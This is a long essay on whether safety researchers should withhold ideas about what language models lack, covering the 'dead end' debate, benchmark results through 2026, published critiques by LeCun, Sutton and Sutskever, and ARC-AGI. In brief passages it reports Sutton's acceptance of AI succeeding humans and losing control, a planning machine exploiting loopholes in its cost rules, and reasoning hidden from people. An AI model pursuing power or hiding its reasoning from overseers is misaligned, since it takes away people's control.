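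In 2023 he allowed an exception for publications that help safety more than they hasten AGI, though he admitted that this rule can be tricky to apply. His choice of subjects fits it. Before 2025 his neuroscience work centred on drives such as compassion and norm-following, which bear more on an AI's motives than on its capabilities. This suggests that he speaks more freely about the brain's rewards than about its learning algorithm, though that is an inference from his publications, not a boundary he has stated.

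By his own account, his rule has not changed. In June 2026 he wrote that he basically stood by the 2023 post apart from the word "plateau". But in the 2023 post he declined to defend his view that language models are a dead end, and he now gives some of his reasons for it. He says he keeps bringing up language models because their obedience has convinced many people that AI can already follow instructions sensibly, and he thinks this will not carry over to brain-like AGI. To warn people about that, he has to explain how the two kinds of system differ. Some of those differences are also what he thinks language models lack, so he could not have kept them secret without weakening the warning.

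A former Conjecture researcher proposed a more exact test, under which nobody should call an idea hazardous without strong evidence that it meets four conditions. The idea must advance capabilities more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It must also work on real systems at scale, be new to the field, and have no particular value for safety. Almost no diagnosis of what language models lack would count as hazardous under this test, because nobody can show that a missing ingredient works at scale until somebody has built it.

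A safety researcher who expects a change of paradigm and worries especially about neuroscience objected to this with a comparison. In a world with aeroplanes but no rockets, the first rockets would not fly because nobody would have invented the fuel. Inventing it would still be important progress, even though it did nothing for aeroplanes. The same researcher thought the danger depends heavily on who is speaking. Somebody has probably already proposed the right answer and been ignored, so an unknown person who repeats it does little harm. A famous researcher giving a keynote speech, someone who controls funding, or someone who releases code that is ready to run might do much more.

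### What outsiders cannot count

These policies and remarks show that people have withheld ideas, but not how many or how good the ideas were. Under Conjecture's policy, people with no need to know would ideally not even know how many secret projects existed. One of Leake's supporters was tempted to list things that people should never have published, but thought doing so would miss the point. A critic in the same discussion, who believed safety work had produced very few capabilities insights, if any, asked for several examples. The critic suggested that if the examples were too dangerous to name, a trusted third party could confirm that they existed. Such a reviewer could say whether an idea was new and looked promising, but could not be sure it would work unless somebody built it.

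The people who announce their silence may not be typical of those who withhold ideas either. A researcher who has a good idea and says nothing leaves no trace, while someone with a bad idea can announce that it is too dangerous to share. If another team later published the same idea and it worked, dated notes would show that the silent researcher had been right and how long the secret had lasted. But Conjecture told its staff to share information about secret and private projects by word of mouth and to keep it out of writing where possible.

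## How credible is the belief that language models are a dead end?

Byrnes has never published a full case for the first premise, that AGI needs something language models lack. In June 2026 he told a reader that he had written about parts of it in scattered posts and comments and had no plans to put them together. Most of what he has published argues that something better than a language model is possible.

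### The case from the brain

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core and that language models don't have it. His evidence is the uniform learning algorithm that he believes runs across the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million repeating units. For readers who doubt this, he falls back on an argument about the whole brain. The brain's algorithm has to be simple enough to fit in our small genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet people with this same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah.

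Dozens of theories of the cortex contradict one another, and some have led only to toy simulations. But a correct and complete theory would let someone write a program that does what the cortex does. Byrnes guesses that such a program could be trained to human level and run on something like one consumer gaming chip, with a thousandth of the computing power developers used to train language models in 2022.

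The existence of another algorithm is hard to dispute, since people are generally intelligent without being trained on trillions of tokens. The estimate of computing power is much weaker because it depends on Byrnes's opinions about what the brain is computing, which he doesn't defend in the post. Neither point is evidence that language models can't reach AGI, since one algorithm can work without ruling out another.

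Byrnes considers the objection that language models will reach superintelligence before any other approach gets going. He replies that they won't, "not soon, not ever", whatever data, reinforcement learning or supporting software people add, but says he won't argue for this. He admits he could be wrong and doesn't want to discourage anyone from preparing for that possibility.

The reason he gives elsewhere is that imitating people can't take a model far beyond what people already know. A chapter on robots in AAAI (2025), a report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, makes a related argument. A system that only observes the world through text or video learns which things occur together, whereas one that acts can test its ideas about what causes what. The chapter adds that a body is sufficient for such testing but not strictly necessary.

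Both arguments are strongest against a model trained only to predict text. With reinforcement learning, a model can run a program, see it fail and try something else, and any new solution it finds that way isn't copied from anyone. Byrnes told the same reader that in 2026 the term "LLM" obviously includes ever more reinforcement learning with automatic checking, but that he still expects the models to fall short. He must therefore think there is a limit to what such training can add to imitation, but he hasn't published an argument for where that limit lies.

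One reader of Ruthenis's predictions was more specific, arguing that anyone who builds a company or a large piece of software accumulates many interdependent ideas that appear nowhere on the internet. A language model can't have learned these ideas in training, so it must rely on its current input. The reader expected models to struggle more as this material grew, "now and forever". This is a proper theory because it identifies which tasks models should fail at. The reader said this problem was different from a difficulty with long tasks in general, so a model could succeed at some long tasks without refuting the theory.

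A transformer does a limited amount of computation before it produces each token. This seems to restrict how much it can work out, but it isn't enough by itself to establish that language models are a dead end. A commenter on Ruthenis's earlier essay *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023) pointed to mathematical results showing that a model can do more if it writes out intermediate steps. In principle, even a very simple next-token predictor can carry out any computation if its training data spell out the steps in enough detail. However, such data may not exist, and training may not find the right steps without them.

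### Who agrees

Many AI researchers doubt that scaling is enough to reach AGI. In a survey included in the AAAI report, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed in reaching it. The survey had 475 respondents, 67% of them academics and 19% from companies, according to a summary by van der Weij.

Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented the result as a judgement on scaling up large language models. The survey question covered every current approach, but asked only about scaling them up, not whether they were a dead end. Someone who expects a language model to become AGI as soon as it can learn on the job could consistently have answered "very unlikely". The survey supports the size claim, that the present design will never be AGI however large it gets, but provides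 little evidence about the paradigm claim, that no language model of any kind will be.

The 76% may also be based on far fewer than 475 people. Respondents could choose which themes to answer questions on, and only 31% answered those on robots and other embodied systems, a group AAAI warns was self-selected. If the same share answered the question about AGI, the 76% is based on about 150 people. The panel behind the report worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, according to The Decoder, so the answers are too old to reflect most of the results discussed below.

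Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce human-level AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AGI could come as early as 2026, which now has less than three months left. Fortune (2025) contrasted the two views and observed that predictions like Amodei's help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing.

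Among people who work on AI safety, the balance of opinion seems to be reversed. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates, from impression rather than a survey, that probably more than 95% of those working on alignment, safety and governance see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. He includes people who readily agree, when asked, that AI algorithms might change in important ways but who answer every other question as if they won't, so the figure reflects what people assume in their work more than what they believe.

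They may have a good reason to work that way. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes charitably suggested that AI based on language models would arrive sooner and is easier to prepare for. For that reason, a researcher who gave language models even odds of reaching AGI could sensibly spend all their time on them. So neither the 76% nor the 95% is strong evidence about whether language models are a dead end, and the models' results since 2025 are more informative.

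### The record to October 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can handle. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with the increase. By May, METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours.

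METR also warned in May that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The measurements therefore provide little evidence about tasks that take people weeks or months, which are the ones believers in the dead-end view would most like to see measured.

Progress sped up before it reached that limit. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. The post noted that a single jump, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, could account for the difference. It added that developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's without producing any very large leap. The overall progress counts against the prediction that scaling would stall, but it falls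 short of what some enthusiasts had hoped for.

The change in mathematics was greater. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had managed, as the news outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated.

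The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch had found errors in many of its problems, and its corrected Tier 4 had 43 problems instead of 50. This change can't explain the rise, because Astra's score corresponds to about 42 solved problems, which would still be 84% if we added seven failures to bring the total back to 50.

Research problems, unlike test problems, don't have answers that somebody already knows. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by a model it has not made public, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They include claimed results related to the Riemann hypothesis and the Hodge conjecture, two of the most famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI cautioned that results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors, and other mathematicians have had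 almost no time to judge how much the results matter. But if even a modest share are correct and new, language models can do more than rearrange what people have already proved.

Models have done worse in more open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Two papers are a tiny sample, and developers have released stronger models since. But the study's design is unusually good, because the answers could not have been in the agents' training data and the judges knew the problems intimately.

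OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported the same month that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. An agent that needs help this often on tasks of that length is far from able to run a research programme, even if it is already worth paying for.

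So far, language models do best where a computer can check the result, and worse where somebody has to decide which question is worth asking or whether an experiment has answered it. If language models are a dead end, this difference should last. But it may exist only because developers started with the easily checked work, which is the easiest to train on.

### How Ruthenis's predictions have fared

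Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* is useful here because it made specific predictions in March 2025. He called it his baseline but said he wasn't fully committed to it.

His clearest failed prediction was the one with the nearest date. He expected the probability of rival views to "evaporate" by the end of 2025, but by then the models' horizons were growing faster than the year before, and it would have been strange to conclude that his opponents had lost.

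Ruthenis also wrote that language models seemed as bad at staying on course through a long task as they had been in the days of GPT-3.5, and only had more memorised templates to draw on. METR's results are hard to reconcile with that. He anticipated this, objecting that METR's tasks are unrealistically clean, with few ways to go wrong, so the right solution is often the easiest one. That may explain why an agent with a horizon of many hours still needs help with an afternoon's research, but not why the horizon grew so quickly on the same kind of clean task.

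In a reply to a reader, he predicted that more training would let agents work over "ever-so-slightly" longer horizons, at a steeply rising cost. He was wrong about the horizons, at least on METR's tasks, where they have doubled repeatedly. He may have been right about the cost, since developers' spending has also risen steeply and METR's figures don't show how much each doubling cost.

His record on mathematics is mixed. He mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, because he thought it was "not that difficult", but allowed that it might take years. Models exhausted FrontierMath's Tier 4, which did not exist when he wrote, nine months after that date. His more important prediction was that longer chains of thought would not lead to AI solving mathematics. AI has not solved mathematics, but OpenAI's manuscripts bring that outcome closer than he seems to have expected,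 and he had warned that such an outcome might invalidate all his other predictions.

He expected GPT-5 to improve less on GPT-4.5 than GPT-4.5 had on GPT-4, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 to bring "meaningless benchmark jumps". These predictions are hard to score fairly. By GPT-6 he meant a model trained by 2029 with about 10,000 times GPT-4's computing power, so a product called GPT-6 doesn't settle the matter. Benchmark scores have jumped, but the two sides disagree about whether those jumps are meaningless.

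He did better on practical matters. He predicted that reinforcement learning would not generalise far beyond subjects where answers are easy to check, and the contrast between the mathematics results and the rejected papers fits this so far. He also predicted that language models would raise productivity mainly as tools, and thought rumours of tenfold gains in programmers' productivity were greatly exaggerated. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

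He thought reports of AI making discoveries by itself would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. In one of his examples, scientists had chosen a problem they already knew was ripe and picked the right hypothesis out of those the model produced. Something similar may have happened in September 2026, when Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a Copenhagen group had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. A computer-checked proof is much less open to this criticism, because its validity doesn't depend on a generous interpretation.

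His other predictions can't be checked yet. He gave no date for the mass layoffs that he thought companies might come to regret. He expected language models to be useful tools by the 2030s, but he expected no AGI or agents of broad scope until somebody found a different approach, probably in that decade. After that, he expected everyone to die within a year by default. On the predictions we can check, he has been better at judging how useful the models would be than how fast they would improve.

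### Can the restated view be refuted?

In a footnote to his 2023 post *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes offered a weaker sense of "plateau", in which language models would at least slow down enough for another approach to overtake them. This had not happened by 2026. In a June 2026 note, he withdrew the word but kept the claim that language models will always be bad at certain things that matter. He wrote that they might still "plateau" in the sense that a chess program would level off at 50% on a test that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia.

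Dropping the part of a belief that turned out badly and keeping the rest can protect the belief from evidence. It is only partly fair to accuse Byrnes of this, since his doubts were mainly theoretical from the start and he described his forecasting record in 2023 as "basically nonexistent". But the new version of his belief rules out fewer outcomes than the old one, and to test it we need to know which failures he expects to last.

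He has named a few, including the billion-dollar company built without human help and the kind of research that leads to a new AI paradigm. He says language models are worse than people at such research and always will be, and he expects them to assist with it only as other software does. If a language model did most of the work of inventing its successor, he would be wrong about this, and nobody could reasonably call language models a dead end.

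Both tests would come very late. Anyone waiting for a language model to build a billion-dollar company before taking it seriously as a route to AGI would get almost no warning. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that we would find out "one way or the other quite soon", but we could find out soon only if a language model succeeded, which would refute the view. Failure by any given date can't confirm it, because the claim is "not ever".

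A test that could come sooner would extend what Kirgis and colleagues did to more projects, each needing weeks of work and a lot of unpublished background. People who know the problem would judge the results. If the dead-end view is right, better models should keep failing in the same way. The test may soon be practical. If the 16-hour horizon from spring 2026 kept doubling every 135 days, it would reach a working month, about 160 hours, around the middle of 2027.

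The two sides would also need to agree on what counts as a language model. Ruthenis says the approach that finally works might be "a slight tweak to the LLM architecture". One of Byrnes's readers thinks companies could follow a fairly smooth path from today's models to dangerous AGI over several years. As an example of gradual change, one of Ruthenis's readers cited a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Contestants had cut the training time by a factor of 15 through 21 innovations, which affected almost every part of the model. If developers reach AGI by replacing one component after another, each side could claim to have been right, because they could disagree about whether the result is still a language model. They could avoid that argument by deciding now whether, for example, a model that keeps updating its parameters while it works would still count.

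### How far to believe each version

The size claim is probably true. Most of the academics who answered the AAAI question accept something close to it, and today's models still can't retain what they learn on the job without notes or retraining. Ruthenis also cites GPT-4.5, a much-anticipated larger model that was only subtly better than GPT-4 and reportedly disappointed OpenAI. But the claim only rules out relying on size alone, which few developers still do.

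The next version, that no transformer trained only to predict text will be AGI, is also more likely true than not. The arguments about imitation and passive observation apply to it directly. But this version now matters much less in practice, because developers combine text prediction with reinforcement learning.

The boldest of the three claims is that transformer language models cannot reach AGI however developers train them. This is unproven, and it looks weaker than it did in 2023. The models have done things in mathematics that we would not expect from simple imitation, while the best evidence for a lasting limit is a couple of rejected papers and the amount of help agents still need. Someone with a good private theory could reasonably be more confident, but other people have no basis for sharing that confidence without seeing the theory. The full paradigm claim also covers architectures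 nobody has invented, so it must be even less likely.

The argument for silence needs only the claim that size alone won't get language models to AGI, since that already implies something is missing. But who would benefit from learning what is missing depends on whether developers can add it to a language model. If they can, the companies that already run the largest models are in the best position to use it. If AGI needs a new paradigm, the people to worry about are the researchers Byrnes describes in *Foom & Doom 1*, who experiment with toy models and publish their results and code for anyone to use.

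## Why skeptics outside AI safety publish their diagnoses

Some of the best-known critics of language models have spent years explaining what the models lack. Most of them don't share Byrnes's fear of AGI, so his reason for silence doesn't apply to them. Their published work still matters to his argument, because researchers can't withhold ideas that developers can already read.

### From a label to an architecture

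In a June essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) wrote that the fundamental problem with language models is that they don't improve with practice as people do. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to make them useful for his podcast, on small jobs such as choosing clips from a transcript, and rated them five out of ten. A model starts afresh each session, so it doesn't learn from its mistakes as a human editor does. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first wrong note and giving the next student written instructions. He called the missing ability continual learning, but saw "no obvious way" to add it to current models and didn't propose one.

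Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks neural networks need symbolic structure, meaning explicit rules and variables like those in algebra or an ordinary computer program. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarizes his view as the belief that the first AGIs will combine insights from deep learning with something else. A developer could learn from this short version of the diagnosis which older tradition to search, but not how to join it to a neural network.

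Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, is more specific. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver predicted that agents would reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from their own experience instead of from human data. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, he explained that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen. In his view, it has no goal in the outside world, so ordinary use gives it no signal of whether it did well, and it doesn't change when something surprising happens.

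Sutton's alternative has four parts. A policy chooses what to do, a perception component tracks the agent's situation, and a transition model predicts what each action would lead to. The fourth part, a value function, estimates how well things are going, which lets the agent learn long before it reaches a distant goal. Suppose a chess program estimates that it has a 50% chance of winning, captures a piece, and then raises its estimate to 70%. The 20-point rise immediately reinforces the capture. This is temporal difference learning, one of the methods Sutton invented.

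That is a mechanism, but researchers have known most of it for decades. Gerald Tesauro used temporal difference learning to build a world-class backgammon program in the 1990s. A good agent has to apply what it learns in one situation to others, and Sutton acknowledged that no current method is good at ensuring this.

Yann LeCun has published the most detailed proposal of the four. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a machine that plans its actions using six modules. The perception module estimates the current state of the world, the actor proposes sequences of actions, and the world model, an internal simulator, predicts where each sequence would lead. The cost module rates the discomfort of each predicted outcome as a single number. A short-term memory keeps track of states and costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to suit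 the task. The machine looks for the sequence with the lowest predicted cost and carries out its first action.

LeCun also explained how to train the world model. Suppose the model is given one segment of a video and must predict the next. Predicting every pixel would waste computation on details such as the position of individual leaves. LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead turns each segment into a list of numbers that summarises it, and predicts the second summary from the first. An extra variable represents whatever can't be determined from the first segment, so changing that variable produces different plausible futures.

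A system like this could make its predictions always right by giving every video the same summary. The training therefore favours summaries that keep as much information as possible. One existing method, VICReg, does this by making each number in the summary vary enough from one video to another and keeping the numbers from duplicating each other. The training also limits the information in the extra variable, which could otherwise contain the answer the predictor is meant to work out.

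A developer could start work from this description but couldn't finish. LeCun had not worked out the details of the world model, how to build the configurator, or exactly how to train the critic, which is the part of the cost module that predicts future discomfort. He published a longer position paper that June, and Bill Benzon posted its abstract on LessWrong, where people who worry about AGI would see it.

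### The reasons they give

Meta AI normally shared research once it was complete, but it shared LeCun's plan earlier because it hoped to encourage "discussion and collaboration". It said researchers would have to work together to solve such hard problems. This is the ordinary scientific case for publishing. Byrnes also expects other people to build on published ideas, but he regards that as a harm.

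Scientists also publish to get credit. After covering LeCun's paper, VentureBeat updated its story to note that the work touched on earlier research by Jürgen Schmidhuber. A researcher who keeps an idea secret has no public claim to it. Sutton told Patel that he was content to be out of step with his field for decades because he had occasionally turned out to be right. Others can see that he was right only if he stated his views beforehand.

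Money gives critics another reason to speak. LeCun left Meta to start AMI Labs, which he said would continue the research he had pursued for several years (Fortune, 2025). In June 2026, while raising $1 billion for his own approach, he warned that AI laboratories faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they increased their prices (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). At a conference the next month, he explained why he thought language models were a dead end and why he had left Meta to build world models (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Silver has also started a company, whose stated aim is to build a superintelligence that never stops learning.

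LeCun now has a large financial interest in language models being a dead end. But he published his architecture more than three years before he announced his company, so the money can't be the original reason for his diagnosis. The money may affect how often he repeats the diagnosis and how confident he sounds.

Patel's essay grew out of an argument about hype. Two Anthropic researchers had said on his podcast that even if AI progress stalled completely, developers could collect enough data to automate white-collar work within five years. Patel thought less than a quarter of those jobs would go. To explain why, he had to say what the models couldn't do. Anyone else who disputes an inflated claim about language models also needs a reason to be persuasive, and that reason is usually a diagnosis of what the models lack.

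The critics differ more about danger. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction and thinks Dario Amodei is "deluded". Two weeks earlier, LeCun had told an audience in Paris that people who warn of catastrophe do so partly to look ethical, and that language models are too limited to lead to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy (2026) in *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”*. Those limits are no reassurance about AMI Labs, which is trying to remove them.

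Sutton accepts much of what Byrnes expects. He thinks researchers will work out how intelligence operates and go on to create superintelligence. He argues that no authority can unite humanity to decide otherwise and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time, so he considers it inevitable that AI or augmented humans will succeed us. He concedes that some outcomes would be bad and wants change to be voluntary, but he encourages people to think positively about the succession and calls it one of the great stages of the universe. Unlike LeCun, who rejects the premise that earlier AGI is worse because he doesn't expect the disaster, Sutton expects humans to lose control but doesn't regard that as a disaster in itself. Evidence about safety might change LeCun's mind, but changing Sutton's would also require a change in his values.

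Marcus is harder to classify, because he attacks exaggerated claims about language models but also asked the US Senate in 2023 to regulate AI. Patel's view is closest to Byrnes's. He thinks a misaligned superintelligence in 2028 is plausible enough to prepare for. He also thinks an AI that can learn on the job might quickly become superintelligent in effect, because its copies could pool what they learned in different jobs. So he published a description of the one ability he thought might complete a superintelligence. But he expects companies to release a poor version first, giving everyone plenty of warning, so he has less reason than Byrnes to fear that naming the gap will cause a sudden leap.

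### Would the alternative be safer?

Byrnes complains in *Foom & Doom 1* that campaigners against AGI mostly criticize language models, which lets people who want to replace those models claim to be the campaigners' allies. Almost everyone he can think of who does the research he considers most dangerous already describes it in safety-sounding terms, such as "controllability", "robustness", "adaptability" and even "interpretability". He believes they are sincere but mistaken, and expects them to convince their colleagues and regulators too.

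AMI Labs uses this vocabulary, saying it will develop applications "where reliability, controllability, and safety really matter". LeCun has an argument behind these words. In a talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, he called for systems that are controllable and safe by design, whereas developers try to make language models safe through fine-tuning. He wasn't replying to Byrnes, but a reply to Byrnes's complaint would need this kind of argument.

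The cost module in his 2022 design shows what he may have in mind. Part of it is fixed, so the machine can't learn to ignore it, and engineers could use that part to penalise actions that break a rule. They could also read the rules, which is an advantage over a language model, whose aims nobody wrote down. But they would still have to write rules that work in situations they never imagined, and a machine that plans well will find any loophole that lowers its cost. Byrnes has the same worry about reward functions. The machine also relies on the critic to predict later penalties, and in 2022 LeCun didn't yet know how to train the critic. "Safe by design" was a research goal he hadn't reached when he published the plan for the capabilities.

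### A founder who won't explain his answer

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which had raised $3 billion by November 2025. That month he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that language models generalise "dramatically worse than people". Humans are good at learning mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. Sutskever inferred that people have a better way of learning, and that a machine could have one too.

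Patel asked how developers should rethink training. Sutskever said he had many opinions, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely" and this was one that isn't. He was willing to discuss value functions, and suggested that a learner driver improves quickly because people have a very robust sense of how well they are doing. But he said that a value function only makes reinforcement learning more efficient, and that poor generalisation is the more fundamental problem.

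Sutskever blamed "circumstances" for his reticence without saying which ones. Competition is the obvious candidate. His company, SSI, was focused on research instead of products, so its ideas were its main asset. Patel pointed out that larger rivals seemed to spend more on experiments in a year than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever is also concerned about the power of future AI, and an outsider can't tell how much that contributed.

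The effect of keeping quiet depends on the motive. Byrnes keeps quiet so that nobody builds AGI sooner. A company with a trade secret may slow the field a little by keeping the idea from rivals, but its own staff still work on it. Commercial secrecy also hurts safety research, because outsiders can't examine the design until the company chooses to reveal it.

A founder can raise money and still be open about research. LeCun's AMI Labs promises to work with academics through open publications and open-source software. LeCun had already published his architecture, so he had less to hide, and a reputation for openness may help a new company recruit.

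### Did talk of continual learning move the laboratories?

Continual learning is a good test of whether naming a gap gets developers to fill it, because the phrase became very popular. The LessWrong contributor suspected in September 2025 that commentators had already pushed laboratories towards it. Two months later, Sutskever told Patel that Patel had advocated continual learning more than other people had, and was right to do so. By December, Patel was predicting that laboratories would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, though he thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

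Patel was not the first to raise continual learning, though this sequence looks like influence. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, already included a gradual move to it, as a commenter who had worked on the scenario pointed out under Patel's June essay. In the scenario, developers retrain their model every week and later every day, using more and more data from its work. Sutton regards learning during normal life as the basis of reinforcement learning, so his field had the idea long before language models existed.

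Developers also had their own reasons to care. Patel still hired a human editor because the models couldn't learn his preferences, and companies that sell models lose business when their customers do the same. Someone at Anthropic had evidently noticed the problem by June 2025, when its programming tool Claude Code was already compressing long sessions into summaries so that it could keep working. Patel found the summaries unreliable because they sometimes left out the reason for an improvement, and the tool would then undo it.

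Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, suggested in another comment that laboratories weren't doing more because they had easier improvements to make first, and because the inability to learn on the job usually wasn't what held the models back. If he was right, developers knew about the gap and had given it a lower priority. Commentary could have raised that priority, but so could finishing the easier work.

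To show that the commentary caused anything, we would need evidence of a decision, such as a laboratory starting or enlarging a project because of the public argument. Sutskever's compliment isn't enough, since he agreed with Patel but didn't say that Patel had changed SSI's plans. Even a product that fulfils Patel's December prediction would be ambiguous, because a company has reason to apply a fashionable phrase to something it was building anyway. The public evidence is at least as consistent with the commentary accompanying the work as with the commentary causing it.

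The label's one visible effect was to draw out more detailed ideas. Patel had argued that reinforcement learning is too clumsy to resemble the way people learn at work. Greenblatt replied that people probably learn by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, and that developers could train an AI in much the same way, using outside feedback and the AI's own checks on its work. The two obstacles he identified were that current models are poor at judging their own results and learn too little from each attempt. He also warned that another route to continual learning, in which a model reasons in a form people can't read, would greatly increase the risk of misalignment.

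After Patel named what was missing, a safety researcher replied with a comment that both outlined a mechanism and warned about its safety. Byrnes might see this as a reason not to start such conversations, but the warning is useful only to people who know which mechanism it is about, and it came from the same safety researcher who outlined that mechanism.

### What remains to withhold

A researcher who refuses to say that language models lack memory, goals, a world model or symbolic structure keeps very little from developers, who can find all of these diagnoses in interviews and news stories. François Chollet has attached a prize to his diagnosis. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* claims that leading laboratories already have proposals for new paradigms "lying around" and will try them if scaling stops working. The essay names none of these proposals, but LeCun's architecture shows that some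 exist.

Public diagnoses of what language models lack conflict, sometimes directly. LeCun thinks machines can learn about the world largely by watching, as he believes babies do in their first months, while Sutton sees babies waving their hands about and trying things. A researcher who has kept quiet might know which diagnosis is right, and if they could prove it, they would save developers a lot of wasted effort. Without proof, they would only add another opinion to a dispute that LeCun and Sutton, both Turing Award winners, have not settled.

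Mechanisms are different from diagnoses, because the public record lacks the ones a developer would most want. Sutton says nobody has a good way to make learning carry over from one situation to another, and Sutskever won't discuss his opinions about the same problem. LeCun left several parts of his design unfinished. A researcher who had privately solved one of these problems and kept quiet would be withholding something that the critics' interviews and papers don't contain, no matter how often they have named the problem.

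## ARC-AGI: a capability gap published as a prize

François Chollet went further than the other critics: in 2019, while working at Google, he published a test of the ability he thought AI systems lacked, and in 2024 he and a co-founder offered about $1 million to people who could pass it and would publish their methods. Chollet wanted to bring AGI closer, which is the outcome Byrnes keeps quiet to avoid. The history of the test is therefore the closest thing we have to a trial of the argument for silence, although we can't know what would have happened without the prize.

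### Measuring how well a system learns

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argued that AI researchers were wrong to measure intelligence by comparing programs with people at particular tasks, such as chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning. But a program's developers can raise its skill as much as they like by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge, and the program may still be unable to play any other game. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how little data and built-in knowledge a system needs to become good at something new.

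His full definition is long and mathematical. Its core is roughly

I ≈ average of D / (P + E)

where P is the relevant knowledge a system starts with, E is the experience it gets while learning a task, and D is how far the task goes beyond what that knowledge and experience cover. The average is over all the tasks in some stated range. Suppose two programs start with no relevant knowledge and learn a card game to the same standard, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000. If D is the same for both, the faster learner scores 100 times higher on that game. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critique written as questions and answers, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it.

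The test that goes with the definition is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, now called ARC-AGI. It consists of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few examples of one grid turning into another, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is a puzzle invented for illustration, with digits standing for colours and 0 for an empty square.

```
Demonstration 1       Demonstration 2       Test
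0 3 0     0 0 0       4 0 0     0 0 0       7 0 0     ? ? ?
0 0 0  →  0 0 0       0 0 6  →  4 0 0       0 0 2  →  ? ? ?
5 0 0     5 3 0       4 0 0     4 0 6       0 0 2     ? ? ?
```

Demonstration 1 fits both "coloured squares fall until something stops them" and "move every coloured square to the bottom row". In demonstration 2, one 4 comes to rest on top of the other, so only the falling rule works. In the test, the 7 drops to the bottom left and the two 2s stay where they are.

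Most people would see the rule in seconds. The puzzles rely only on ideas that Chollet considered close to innate, such as objects and simple geometry, so having read more gives a solver no advantage. Each puzzle has its own rule, and working out one doesn't reveal the next. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies analogy, described ARC as a promising benchmark in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). She reported that Chollet had designed 1,000 puzzles by hand and kept some hidden for scoring.

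### A prize for open progress

Chollet expected his test to speed up research. He wrote in 2019 that clear goals and benchmarks are among the strongest drivers of scientific progress, and that benchmarks have often had the most effect when teams compete on them. Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, hosted a three-month ARC contest in 2020, but most of the field ignored the benchmark for several more years.

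In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, launched the ARC Prize. In an interview that month, Chollet told Patel the goal was to accelerate progress towards AGI. He also said OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years, because it had led other laboratories to stop publishing their best research and had drawn everyone into working on language models, which he called an "off-ramp" on the way to AGI. The prize was meant to remedy both problems. It pays for other approaches, and the winners publish their work.

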